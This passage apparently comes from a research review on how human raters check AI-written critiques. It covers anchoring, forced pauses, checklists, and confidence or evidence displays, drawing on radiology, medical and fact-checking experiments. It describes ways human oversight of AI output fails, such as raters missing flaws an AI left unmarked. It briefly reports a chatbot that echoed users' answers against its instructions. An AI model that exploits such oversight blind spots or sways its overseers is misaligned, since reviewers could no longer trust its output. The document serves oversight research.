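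The radiologists also dropped 18 of their roughly 770 findings that the AI had not flagged, so locking in their initial judgments would have preserved very little. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that people's own judgments eroded much more when they gave overall verdicts. In the study, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. In one of three cases, a fictitious AI system gave an assessment that contradicted the statements.

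Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% gave the verdict that the statements supported, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. The people who had judged first then saw the incorrect assessment too, and could confirm or change their verdict. Their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. With the AI's assessment on screen, 31% of those who had judged first gave the right verdict in all three misleading cases, compared with 30% of those who had not.

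*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on the use of AI models as graders, oversimplifies this work by citing it as evidence that people usually agree blindly with an AI judge. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants ended up endorsing the AI's wrong assessment. By subtraction, 67 chose "medium", so compromising was much more common than fully accepting the AI's view. A rater who marks an answer out of seven could make the same compromise, and it wouldn't be visible in the final score.

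Raters who kept their first verdict would have avoided this loss, but they would also have gained nothing from correct advice. In the first experiment's two cases where the AI was right, 63% of people who had already seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. The second experiment, which used a finer scale, found no significant difference of this kind. Raters who list flaws avoid this tradeoff, because they can keep their own entries and still accept good comments.

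### Mammography software as a second reader

Radiologists have tried both orders for decades. With software as a second reader, the radiologist reads the images alone, then looks at the software's marks and decides on the final findings. With software as a concurrent reader, the marks are visible from the start. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret mammograms before seeing the marks. It also instructs them not to disregard a finding of their own because the software left it unmarked, which effectively locks their initial list of findings.

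One study in the review, by Freer and Ulissey, shows why both lists matter. Radiologists detected 41 of 49 lesions and the software detected 40. If at least one of them detected each of the 49, the radiologists found nine that the software missed, and the software found eight that they missed. The radiologists also rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, so they reconciled the two lists almost entirely by dismissing false marks.

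*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compares the two orders using students rather than radiologists. Twenty students each judged 1,000 mammograms with the computer's marks shown from the start and another 1,000 with the marks shown only after a first answer. One image in ten contained a cancer. Overall, the students missed 21% of cancers when they answered first and 29% when they saw the marks immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms.

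Those totals combine three different results. When the software had marked the cancer correctly, students who answered first missed more cancers (11% compared with 6%). When it had marked the wrong place, they missed fewer. When it had marked nothing, there was no significant difference, though the evidence for no effect was weak. This last case is the closest match to a critic reporting no flaws in an answer, so answering first showed no significant benefit where a rater would most need it.

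The improvement on misplaced marks may not reflect better searching either. Students only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where, so someone who answered "yes" because of a mark in the wrong place got credit for finding the cancer. Second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for first answers, so students were hardly searching again. The researchers' explanation is that students trusted the software to have spotted something they had missed.

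The 5-point loss on correctly marked cancers is easier to interpret and is consistent with people defending their first answer. A 5-point fall in *a* would cancel out a 7.5-point rise in *u* if the critic flags 6 of 10 flaws, and a 45-point rise if it flags 9.

Asking people to look first, without recording what they see, appears to offer little protection. Readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to do this, but they still missed more of the cancers the software hadn't marked than readers without the software did.

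### A careless first pass

A rater who knows that a critique is coming has less reason to search hard. In an eye-tracking study described in the paper on the mammography experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues found that people looked at a smaller part of each image when they expected to see the software's marks afterwards than when they had no software. They may have relied on the marks to catch what they missed.

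The mammography experiment is evidence against that concern, because its students missed fewer cancers when they answered first. But it compared answering first only with seeing the marks immediately. It had no group that never saw marks, so it can't show whether the first pass was as thorough as an unaided search. Both results could be true if the first pass is worse than an unaided search but better than one guided by marks from the start.

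For critiques, the difference determines how much *u* recovers. If raters who expect help find only 30% of unflagged flaws on their first pass, not 50%, and *a* stays at 0.9, the hypothetical total is 6.6 flaws. They find 6.2 with the critique alone, so the gain is only a third of what was hoped for.

A rater's first judgment can also be weak because the task is hard. The essay on AI graders argues that people who grade without support interpret guidelines differently, overlook relevant information, and change their criteria as they see more answers. It recommends instead that experts decide what information a good answer needs and that a language model search the answers for it. In the *Titanic* example, the expert would write down, before any critique could draw attention elsewhere, that this was the ship's first voyage. That would help catch flaws the expert can anticipate, but not an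 invented detail that nobody thought to list.

### Experiments with language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomized trial with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through written medical cases, giving possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. Some could use the AI from the start. Others answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. They saw its analysis and a comparison of its views with theirs, and could then revise their answers.

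Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who answered first scored 8.9 points lower, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16 points.

These doctors seemed more willing than the radiologists to change their first answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI was more accurate than the unaided doctors and explained its reasoning, so they had better reason to change their minds than the radiologists did. Locking their whole answer would have prevented the 12 drops in score but also the 52 gains.

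The doctors who answered first may also have received worse help. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it had not. A critique that repeats the rater's answers adds little, so an independent-first system should generate the critique without giving the AI those answers.

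Two other recent papers do not settle the main question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding a language model's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, the evidence considered and a confidence level. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first view. *Thinking Twice* (2026) uses brain teasers to compare immediate help from ChatGPT with help after an optional first attempt. Each puzzle has five options, one of them correct, so there are no unflagged flaws to find.

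Forming a view first might help people maintain their own checking skills over time. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised judging health claims with an AI that gave either its answer or evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI answers, and the evidence-first group showed no advantage. The two versions also differed in whether people committed to an initial judgment, could revise it and received feedback. The AI's answers were always correct, so the study could not measure whether people caught its mistakes.

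A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that measured *u* when raters list flaws before seeing an AI critique. The case for locking that list rests on reasoning and on evidence from X-rays, mammograms, diagnoses and verdicts.

### Who reconciles, and what it costs

Someone other than the rater could reconcile the rater's list of flaws with the critique. Agudo and colleagues recommend that an outside auditor or committee make the final decision when a person and an AI disagree. This third party has no earlier judgement to defend, but could still defer to the critic. Showing all the reported flaws in one list, without saying which came from the rater and which from the critic, would remove one reason to favour either. The third party would still need to check each flaw against the answer being rated. Two independent lists can also be used to estimate how many flaws both missed.

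Judging first may add only a modest amount of time for a single rater. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they judged before seeing the AI's output, although times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference of more than a minute. Everett and colleagues' doctors averaged 631 seconds per case with the AI from the outset and 688 when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Six doctors, all in the group that answered first, had not followed the instructions. Without them, that group averaged 723 seconds, about 15% longer than the group that had the AI from the outset. Even so, *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers on performance* suggests that having to read scans twice may have discouraged the use of detection software on lung scans.

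Raters' unwillingness may be a bigger obstacle than time. The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw it from the start, and they were more likely to feel that it slowed them down. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant with so few participants. But raters who find the critique a nuisance have little reason to read it carefully in the final step.

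A second rater costs far more, but also does a second search. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist read 99,013 mammograms without knowing the first reader's conclusions. The first reader's recalls for further tests led to 616 cancers being found. The second reader's added 82, or 13% more, but required 612 extra recalls. One reader with software can sometimes find about as many cancers as two readers, with less work. In a British trial that *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* draws on, one reader with software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

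## Do forced pauses, required answers and checklists help?

Changing the screen that a single rater works on is cheaper than adding a second rater. Cognitive forcing adds a step, at the moment of decision, that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes the person think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" and deliberately rule out an alternative diagnosis. The clinical studies it cites suggest that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

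Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely make the effort to weigh the reasons given for each piece of AI advice and reject it when the reasons are bad, though designers often assume they do. Instead, people form a rule of thumb about how good the AI is in general and apply it to all its suggestions. Adding explanations can then backfire, because people take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence.

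A rater who has found a critic's first ten comments sound may accept the eleventh without checking it. The same rater might also assume that a passage with no comment is fine. A required step, such as a pause, a question or a checklist, could interrupt either habit, depending on where it appears and what the rater has to look at.

### Swapping ingredients with an unreliable assistant

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on 199 crowdworkers, who looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested four replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

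Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the advice and its explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. Three further designs added forcing:

- *On request*: the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- *Decide first*: the participant chose alone, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- *Wait*: a message claimed for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice appeared.

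| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (by subtraction) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, immediate advice lowered participants' scores by 41 percentage points, and forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. Participants followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it. On the stricter measure of choosing both ingredients correctly, participants scored 18% on these meals without AI, 3% with immediate advice and 9% with forcing.

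Forcing did not improve performance across all meals. This may be because participants seem to have lost about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right (bottom row of the table), which were three times as common as meals where it was wrong. That row is approximate because it comes from adjusted averages, and chance could explain a 5-point gap. But it matches the pattern that a safeguard has to avoid, in which raters find more of what the AI missed but use less of what it got right.

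The AI's errors in this experiment resemble unflagged flaws. The AI failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so it left that ingredient off its list and suggested removing another. To catch the error, a participant had to notice an ingredient on the plate that the AI had not listed. The figures in the table therefore roughly correspond to *u* with no critique (49%), with a critique alone (8%) and with a safeguard added (27%).

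The equivalence is only rough. Participants could remove just one ingredient, so they had to reject the AI's suggestion to choose the one it had overlooked. A rater can accept every good comment and still add a missed flaw. A plate also has about ten ingredients to consider, while a long answer may contain hundreds of claims.

All three forcing designs let participants study the plate before the advice appeared, which may be why they helped with omissions. None of the reported designs imposed a pause after the advice appeared, so the experiment doesn't support using a timer that only delays submission. Raters could spend that time rereading the comments.

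The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. A short wait is easier to build than independent-first review and may work as well, but the experiment was too small to show that. Students in the earlier mammography experiment missed more cancers when advice was given only on request, which is some evidence against that design.

### Who benefits and who objects

According to Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the direct comparison shows only a mild dislike. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though chance could explain those differences, and they found the task no harder. The stronger evidence is that higher trust and liking correlated with worse performance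 on the meals where the AI was wrong.

The benefit may also depend on personality. Buçinca and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. On the meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the upper half, but only from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the change was not significant.

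The 6-point difference between the two gains is uncertain, because it is only about one and a half times its standard error. For choosing the right ingredient to remove, the gains were almost equal, from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The dislike came from the upper half, who trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than immediate advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter steps might suit people who get less enjoyment from thinking, since these people seem to need the steps more and don't seem to mind them more.

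Forcing steps do not always reduce even the error they target. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants made psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking).

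### Making the rater fill something in

Another way to make people think is to give them a partial explanation, which leaves out some of the AI's reasoning so that they have to reconstruct it. Two experiments published in 2025, with 264 and 210 participants, tested this idea. According to *AI Watchdog*, people who saw partial solutions relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw complete solutions relied on wrong answers least. This may be because errors are easier to catch when the whole solution is visible.

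In the *Titanic* example, a partial comment might read "check the destination" without mentioning New York. The rater would have to look up the route and would be less likely to accept a wrong correction. But the comment would still direct the rater to the destination, not the voyage number.

Designers can also ask users questions about the AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, say the meal experiment made users consider why the AI might be wrong, though none of its three designs asked them to. Their own experiment came closer to asking this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting, each with an AI's step-by-step plan and the draft it had produced from that plan. Three of the plans contained one planted error each, which carried over into the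 draft.

Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, completed a forcing exercise, and rated it again. One group picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, while combining the two exercises appeared ineffective or even harmful. Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, so raters' preferences may be a poor guide to which exercise to adopt.

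A similar question about a critique would be "What does this comment assume?". It might lead a rater to check whether the *Titanic* sank on 14 April and reject the false flag. It is unclear whether such a question would help raters notice omissions. One of the three planted errors was a missing step, but the questions were about steps that were in the plan. Ghosh and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare types of error, so an overall fall in overreliance is not evidence that people noticed the missing step.

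### When disagreeing takes more work

Required answers can also backfire. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had set the figures by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong. All participants had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, and half also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

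Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. The study's abstract describes the missed errors as reduced engagement, but overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After adjustment for participants' characteristics and the time they took, accuracy did not differ. The extra work may have made some people lazy and others more careful, since typing a correction requires knowing a better figure. The equivalent for critiques would be raters accepting more of the AI's claims, whether or not those claims were right.

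Survey researchers know that when one answer leads to a follow-up question and another doesn't, some people choose the answer that avoids the follow-up. Critique forms often have the same imbalance in effort. If the software pre-fills the critic's comments, keeping one takes no work, while reporting a flaw the critic missed means finding the passage, understanding the problem and describing it. Requiring raters to justify every addition would make the imbalance worse.

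Two changes can reduce the incentive to accept an AI comment just to avoid extra work. A team can require the same effort for every answer, for example one sentence of evidence whether the rater accepts or rejects a comment. Or it can divide the work, as Beck and colleagues suggest, with one group judging whether the AI's output is right and another correcting what the first group rejects. Raters could then mark a phrase such as "second voyage" as suspect with a click and leave someone else to find the correct fact.

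The same experiment also tested the rule-of-thumb theory. The first three figures each participant saw were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how they judged the next seven. If people follow a general rule about the AI, they didn't form it from three examples. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have examined each figure anew.

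The first explanation has some support. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. A forcing step that only shows raters a few of the critic's mistakes at the start of a session may therefore do little to change their habits.

### Sending the rater to the unmarked parts

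Most of these steps ask the rater to think harder about the AI's output, which here means the critique's comments. They may therefore raise *r*, but they give the rater no reason to read "second voyage". To raise *u*, a step has to direct the rater's attention to the parts of the answer that the critic left unmarked.

A step attached to comments can even reduce the number of real flaws found. In the earlier hypothetical example, raters with the critique alone find 6.2 of 10 flaws. Suppose a question about each comment makes raters warier, and *a* falls in the same proportion as correct choices seem to have fallen in the meal experiment when the AI was right. Then *a* would drop from 0.9 to about 0.84, and the total to 5.8. That loss may be acceptable if false flags are common and harmful, but the step doesn't improve raters' own search for flaws the critique missed.

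A section-by-section checklist directs the rater's search for errors to each part of the reply. For the reply about the *Titanic*, the software could list the port of departure, the departure date, the destination, the voyage number, the collision and the sinking. The rater couldn't finish without entering a verdict on each item, including the voyage number, whether or not the critic had commented on it.

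Fogliato and colleagues gave their veterinary radiologists a form that was in effect a checklist, which may be why seeing the AI's output first did so little harm to their search. Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram readers had no checklist and made a single recall decision per patient. They did much worse with the software than without it on cancers it had failed to mark. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and none of the veterinary radiologists worked without the checklist.

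Requiring an answer for every part differs from telling people to look, which did not prevent omissions among Alberdi and colleagues' readers or Skitka's students. A checklist adds a record for each part, but a rater can fill in an entry without looking at the part.

A checklist's usefulness also depends on whether it lists types of flaw or passages of the answer to check. A list of flaw types, such as wrong dates, faulty arithmetic or ignored instructions, works for many different answers, but it prompts raters only for problems that its writer anticipated. A list of passages can help raters catch an invented detail that nobody expected, but it can't point them to something missing, such as a safety warning. Raters therefore need a separate question about what the answer leaves out, which they can best judge from the original request.

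Research on data analysis, a neighbouring field, gives some support for breaking work into parts. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which splitting a task into editable subgoals and assumptions made people better at verifying and steering the AI's output. However, this method laid out the AI's own work and did not require people to search places that an AI reviewer had passed over.

For a long answer or a large program, checking every part may take too much time. The software could instead assign the rater some of the unmarked passages. Let *f* be the share of unmarked text assigned and *q* the share of those checks that the rater carries out properly. If flaws are spread evenly, and a proper check restores the unaided rate of 0.5 from the 0.2 seen with the critique alone, then

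*u* = 0.2 + 0.3 × *f* × *q*.

If raters must check half of the unmarked text and do every check properly, *u* is 0.35 and they find 6.8 flaws in total, assuming *a* stays at 0.9. If they do only half of the checks properly, they find 6.5, which halves the benefit.

The formula also assumes that raters search the rest of the text as well as they did before, but a list of assigned passages can narrow their attention, just as a critique can. A rater who has checked the four passages on the list may feel entitled to ignore the others. If the team chooses passages at random for each rater, different raters will tend to neglect different parts, so pooling their findings recovers some of what each one missed. A team that knows its critic's weaknesses could assign more passages of the kind in which the critic tends to miss faults, such as code whose faults depend on other files.

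### Clicking through

Raters may learn to get past all these steps without thinking. For example, they may look at their phones during a forced pause or tick every item on a checklist without checking it. The experiments give some support to this concern, but none lasted long enough to measure how quickly it happens.

The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, with 12 scored questions under each design. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people but excluded 49 from the analysis for choosing to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. The reported benefit therefore applies to people who were at least looking at the photographs. A company that hires raters the same way may find that nearly one in five answers carelessly, and those raters are the least likely to take a pause seriously.

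Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. They may have grown careless or learned the task. The first three tables were also the same for everyone, so those particular tables may have needed more time. Total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. Beck and colleagues warn that ten tables may be too few to reveal fatigue, and that people might avoid the extra typing more as a task goes on.

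Some questions are easier than others to answer without thinking. In the assumptions exercise, Ghosh and colleagues' participants could pick from multiple-choice options, had to respond about only one step of the plan, and could not give a wrong answer. That keeps the burden low, but the software can't distinguish a considered answer from a random click. On a checklist, the easiest answer will usually be "no flaw", particularly if choosing "flaw" opens a text box.

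A stronger version would require evidence of checking, whichever answer the rater gives. For the voyage number, the rater might have to paste a line from a source that confirms or contradicts it. This is harder to fake than a tick, but it takes longer, and most lines of most answers will contain no errors.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective forcing steps for the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That could limit both the annoyance and the habit of clicking through, but those cases are hard to choose. A rule that triggers the step when a comment looks doubtful would tend to catch false flags. It would never trigger when the critique lists no problems, yet the mammogram readers' performance fell most on films with no marks at all. A step meant to get raters searching for problems themselves also has to appear on some answers with empty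 critiques.

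## Does it help to show the critic's confidence, or its evidence without a verdict?

A team can change what the critique displays instead of adding forcing steps, which give the rater more to do. The critique can show how confident the critic is in each comment, or it can leave out the critic's conclusions and show only the sources it found. The critic in Saunders and colleagues' study displayed an estimate of how helpful each comment was, which is similar to showing its confidence.

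### Calibration and its limit

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the critic is right. Suppose a critic gives ten comments 90% confidence and another ten 60%. If nine of the first ten and six of the second ten describe real flaws, the critic is well calibrated. If only six of the first ten do, it is overconfident, and a rater who trusts the 90% figure will accept too many false criticisms.

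In the *Titanic* example, the critic might assign 95% confidence to its comment about Boston and 55% to its mistaken comment about the date. A rater short of time would look up the date first and reject that comment. Showing calibrated confidence could therefore raise *r*, the share of false flags rejected, without lowering *a*.

A critic's confidence in its comments doesn't show the rater how many flaws the critic missed. The phrase "second voyage", for example, has no comment and so no confidence figure. Suppose the critic makes ten comments, each with 90% confidence, and nine are right. If the answers contain 15 flaws, the critic has missed six, or 40%. If they contain 90, it has missed 81, or 90%. The rater sees the same comments and figures in both cases.

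Confidence displays may even discourage raters from searching for errors. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a method for estimating how uncertain a model is about each passage it writes. It warns that readers who see some passages highlighted may reasonably assume the rest have been checked, and it recommends avoiding designs that give this impression.

A critic could instead report the chance that it has missed a serious flaw, which it would have to estimate from its record on similar answers. The rater could use that figure to decide how hard to search, but not where. A coverage statement, which lists what the critic did and did not check, would also help the rater decide where to search. For the *Titanic* reply, it might list the ports and dates as checked against an encyclopedia, and the voyage number and the collision as unchecked.

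### Graded marks and stated accuracy in imaging

Detection software for medical images can estimate how likely each spot is to be a tumour, but it often shows only a mark or no mark. A graded display would show the likelihood itself. This could help with some omissions, because a spot just below the cutoff would get a faint mark.

A fixed cutoff can exaggerate small differences in confidence. In Fogliato and colleagues' X-ray experiment, seeing the AI's flags from the start widened the gap in reporting rates between findings just above and just below the cutoff by about 13 percentage points.

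A graded display can only help with flaws that the critic detects, even weakly, though. If the critic detected no problem with the voyage number, the display wouldn't mark it even faintly. Showing every weak detection would also give the rater more false alarms to reject.

Another option is to tell people how reliable the software is overall. Patterson and Kunar interpret the earlier experiment by Kunar and Watson as evidence that people search more exhaustively when told the software is less accurate. If so, a general warning can make people search more thoroughly, which a figure beside each mark cannot do. However, their measure did not separate misses from false alarms.

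Telling people how accurate the software is can also make their decisions worse, as it did in an experiment reported in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. Participants searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained an added cancer, and the seven conditions varied how accurate the software was and whether participants knew this. The finding may not contradict Kunar and Watson's result, since a strong warning is mainly an instruction to be careful, while an accuracy figure can also reassure people.

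### Uncertainty displays for language models

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing a language model's uncertainty. The 192 US participants, none with a medical job, answered eight hard medical questions, each with two options. Each question came with an answer from the model, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow the answer's links or search the web before choosing.

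One group saw the answer with no measure of uncertainty. Another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw the answer with its most uncertain words shaded red.

None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants got 66% right without uncertainty information and 62% to 65% with it, and the differences were not significant. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and there was no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking a few doubtful words may have reassured people about the others, much as *SpanUQ* warns.

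The diagram did not increase agreement, but it reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for those who saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues think participants may have used the scores as a substitute for checking. A rater could use a critique that looks thorough in the same way, and stop reading the parts of the answer it doesn't mention.

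The experiment does not isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in layout and in how the model produced the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues left the scores uncalibrated to reflect current systems, which are often overconfident. The questions may also have been too hard for checking to help much. One participant reported carefully checking answers with web searches and being very confident in them, but got only half right.

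### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared more displays, using confidence figures that were fairly well calibrated. They collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the study treated the majority rating as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that produced that verdict became its confidence. If 20 of 33 runs resulted in a verdict of "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

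Overall, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual crowdworkers judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and did worse than people. Jain and colleagues used these sentences to compare ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and the last saw two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts.

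| What raters saw | Correct, all 280 | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

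The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper gives two figures for unaided raters' overall accuracy, 69.3% in a chart caption and 67.3% in its statistical appendix. The 67.3% fits the breakdown by whether the AI was right. With that as the baseline, showing evidence raised accuracy by 6 points rather than 4.

Raters who saw only the AI's evidence (search results and quotations) did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and showed no sign of doing worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did even better when it was right, but about 16 points worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

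Adding a well-calibrated confidence figure to the full display, next to a persuasive argument, did not stop raters from relying too much on the AI. The interface labelled even 65% as "low", so all 280 of these sentences would have carried that label. Raters were told that the percentage was roughly the chance that the AI's verdict was right, but they still followed wrong verdicts often enough to do significantly worse than unaided raters.

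A verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also increased errors when the AI was wrong, while a verdict alone had no statistically significant effect. This difference doesn't show that the confidence figure made the verdict more misleading, because the largest estimated harm among the displays without a significant effect was almost as big.

The advantage of showing evidence is also less secure than it looks in the table. Its overall gain had a p-value of 0.023, which is weak support when nine displays are compared with the same baseline. Showing evidence did significantly better than showing the verdict with a confidence figure or showing the opposing write-ups, but not significantly better than the other displays. When the AI was wrong, the results don't rule out a loss of roughly 5 points from showing evidence.

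Other experiments partly support the idea that people can use supporting material to check an AI's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and it suggests using software to detect and highlight them. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked language models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when the supporting facts were highlighted. *HoT* also cites an earlier finding that poor highlights make people less accurate.

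Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, took longer per sentence with every form of assistance. Those shown only search results took longest, perhaps because they had the most to read, and those shown evidence also slowed considerably.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Hiding the verdict lowers raters' scores when the AI is usually right. On the 280 sentences, raters shown only the evidence scored about 7 points lower than those shown the full display when the AI was right, and about 19 points higher when it was wrong. At those rates, hiding the verdict helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. The rates may differ on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some other displays outperformed evidence where the AI was more confident.

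For critiques, this means hiding the verdict may suit doubtful comments better than reliable ones. Raters who have to work out from a quotation what is wrong may overlook some flagged flaws, which does the most harm when the critic is usually right. A team could show verdicts for the kinds of comments the critic usually gets right and only evidence for the rest, but raters might then treat a missing verdict as a sign that the comment is wrong.

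Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence without relying on raters to interpret it. They accepted the AI's rating on sentences where its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters on the other 280. This gave 89.3% accuracy with unaided raters, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when they repeated the evidence condition with more ratings per sentence. They chose the cutoff using the same sentences, so accuracy on new ones could be somewhat lower.

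This arrangement leaves many of the AI's errors with no human check. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, of which about 125 were above the cutoff. *SpanUQ* notes that measuring confidence by agreement between runs can't catch a mistake the model makes every time. A critic that overlooks the same flaw in all 50 runs would also look completely consistent.

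### Raters with more practice

In a later round of the experiment, evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. By then, the pool of raters had more practice at checking facts, and unaided raters scored 74.1% on the same 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. That is slightly above the 73.3% that the earlier raters had reached with evidence. The full display with confidence reduced raters' accuracy to 70.0%.

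Practice may not fully explain the higher baseline. People who kept returning to the task may have been better at it from the start, and participants in this round could join more than one group. Still, a display that helps new crowdworkers may be useless or harmful for the experienced raters an AI company employs. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters need different help as they improve.

### Wrong verdicts and missing flaws

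These experiments don't measure *u*, because raters made a single judgment about each sentence and always knew which sentence to judge. Raters who followed a wrong AI verdict either overlooked an error, when the AI called a false sentence accurate, or accepted a false flag, when it called a true sentence inaccurate. The published results combine the two. An explicit verdict of "accurate" also differs from a critique that never mentions the passage.

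The assistant could still miss part of a sentence. It first divided each sentence into claims, and if it left one out, its reasoning and evidence might not cover it. The interface warned that "some claims might be missing", but every assisted group saw this warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that they sorted the results by the final verdict, not by whether the steps behind it were correct.

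Evidence without a verdict could still help raters notice errors that the critic did not flag. To check the destination in the *Titanic* reply, a critic might retrieve a sentence saying that the ship left Southampton for New York on its maiden voyage. A rater who also saw a verdict might look only at "New York", whereas a rater who saw only the sentence would have to compare all of it with the reply and might notice that "second voyage" is wrong. This would only work for errors near the claim the critic was checking, and no result from Jain and colleagues' study confirms it.

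### Saying what the critic checked

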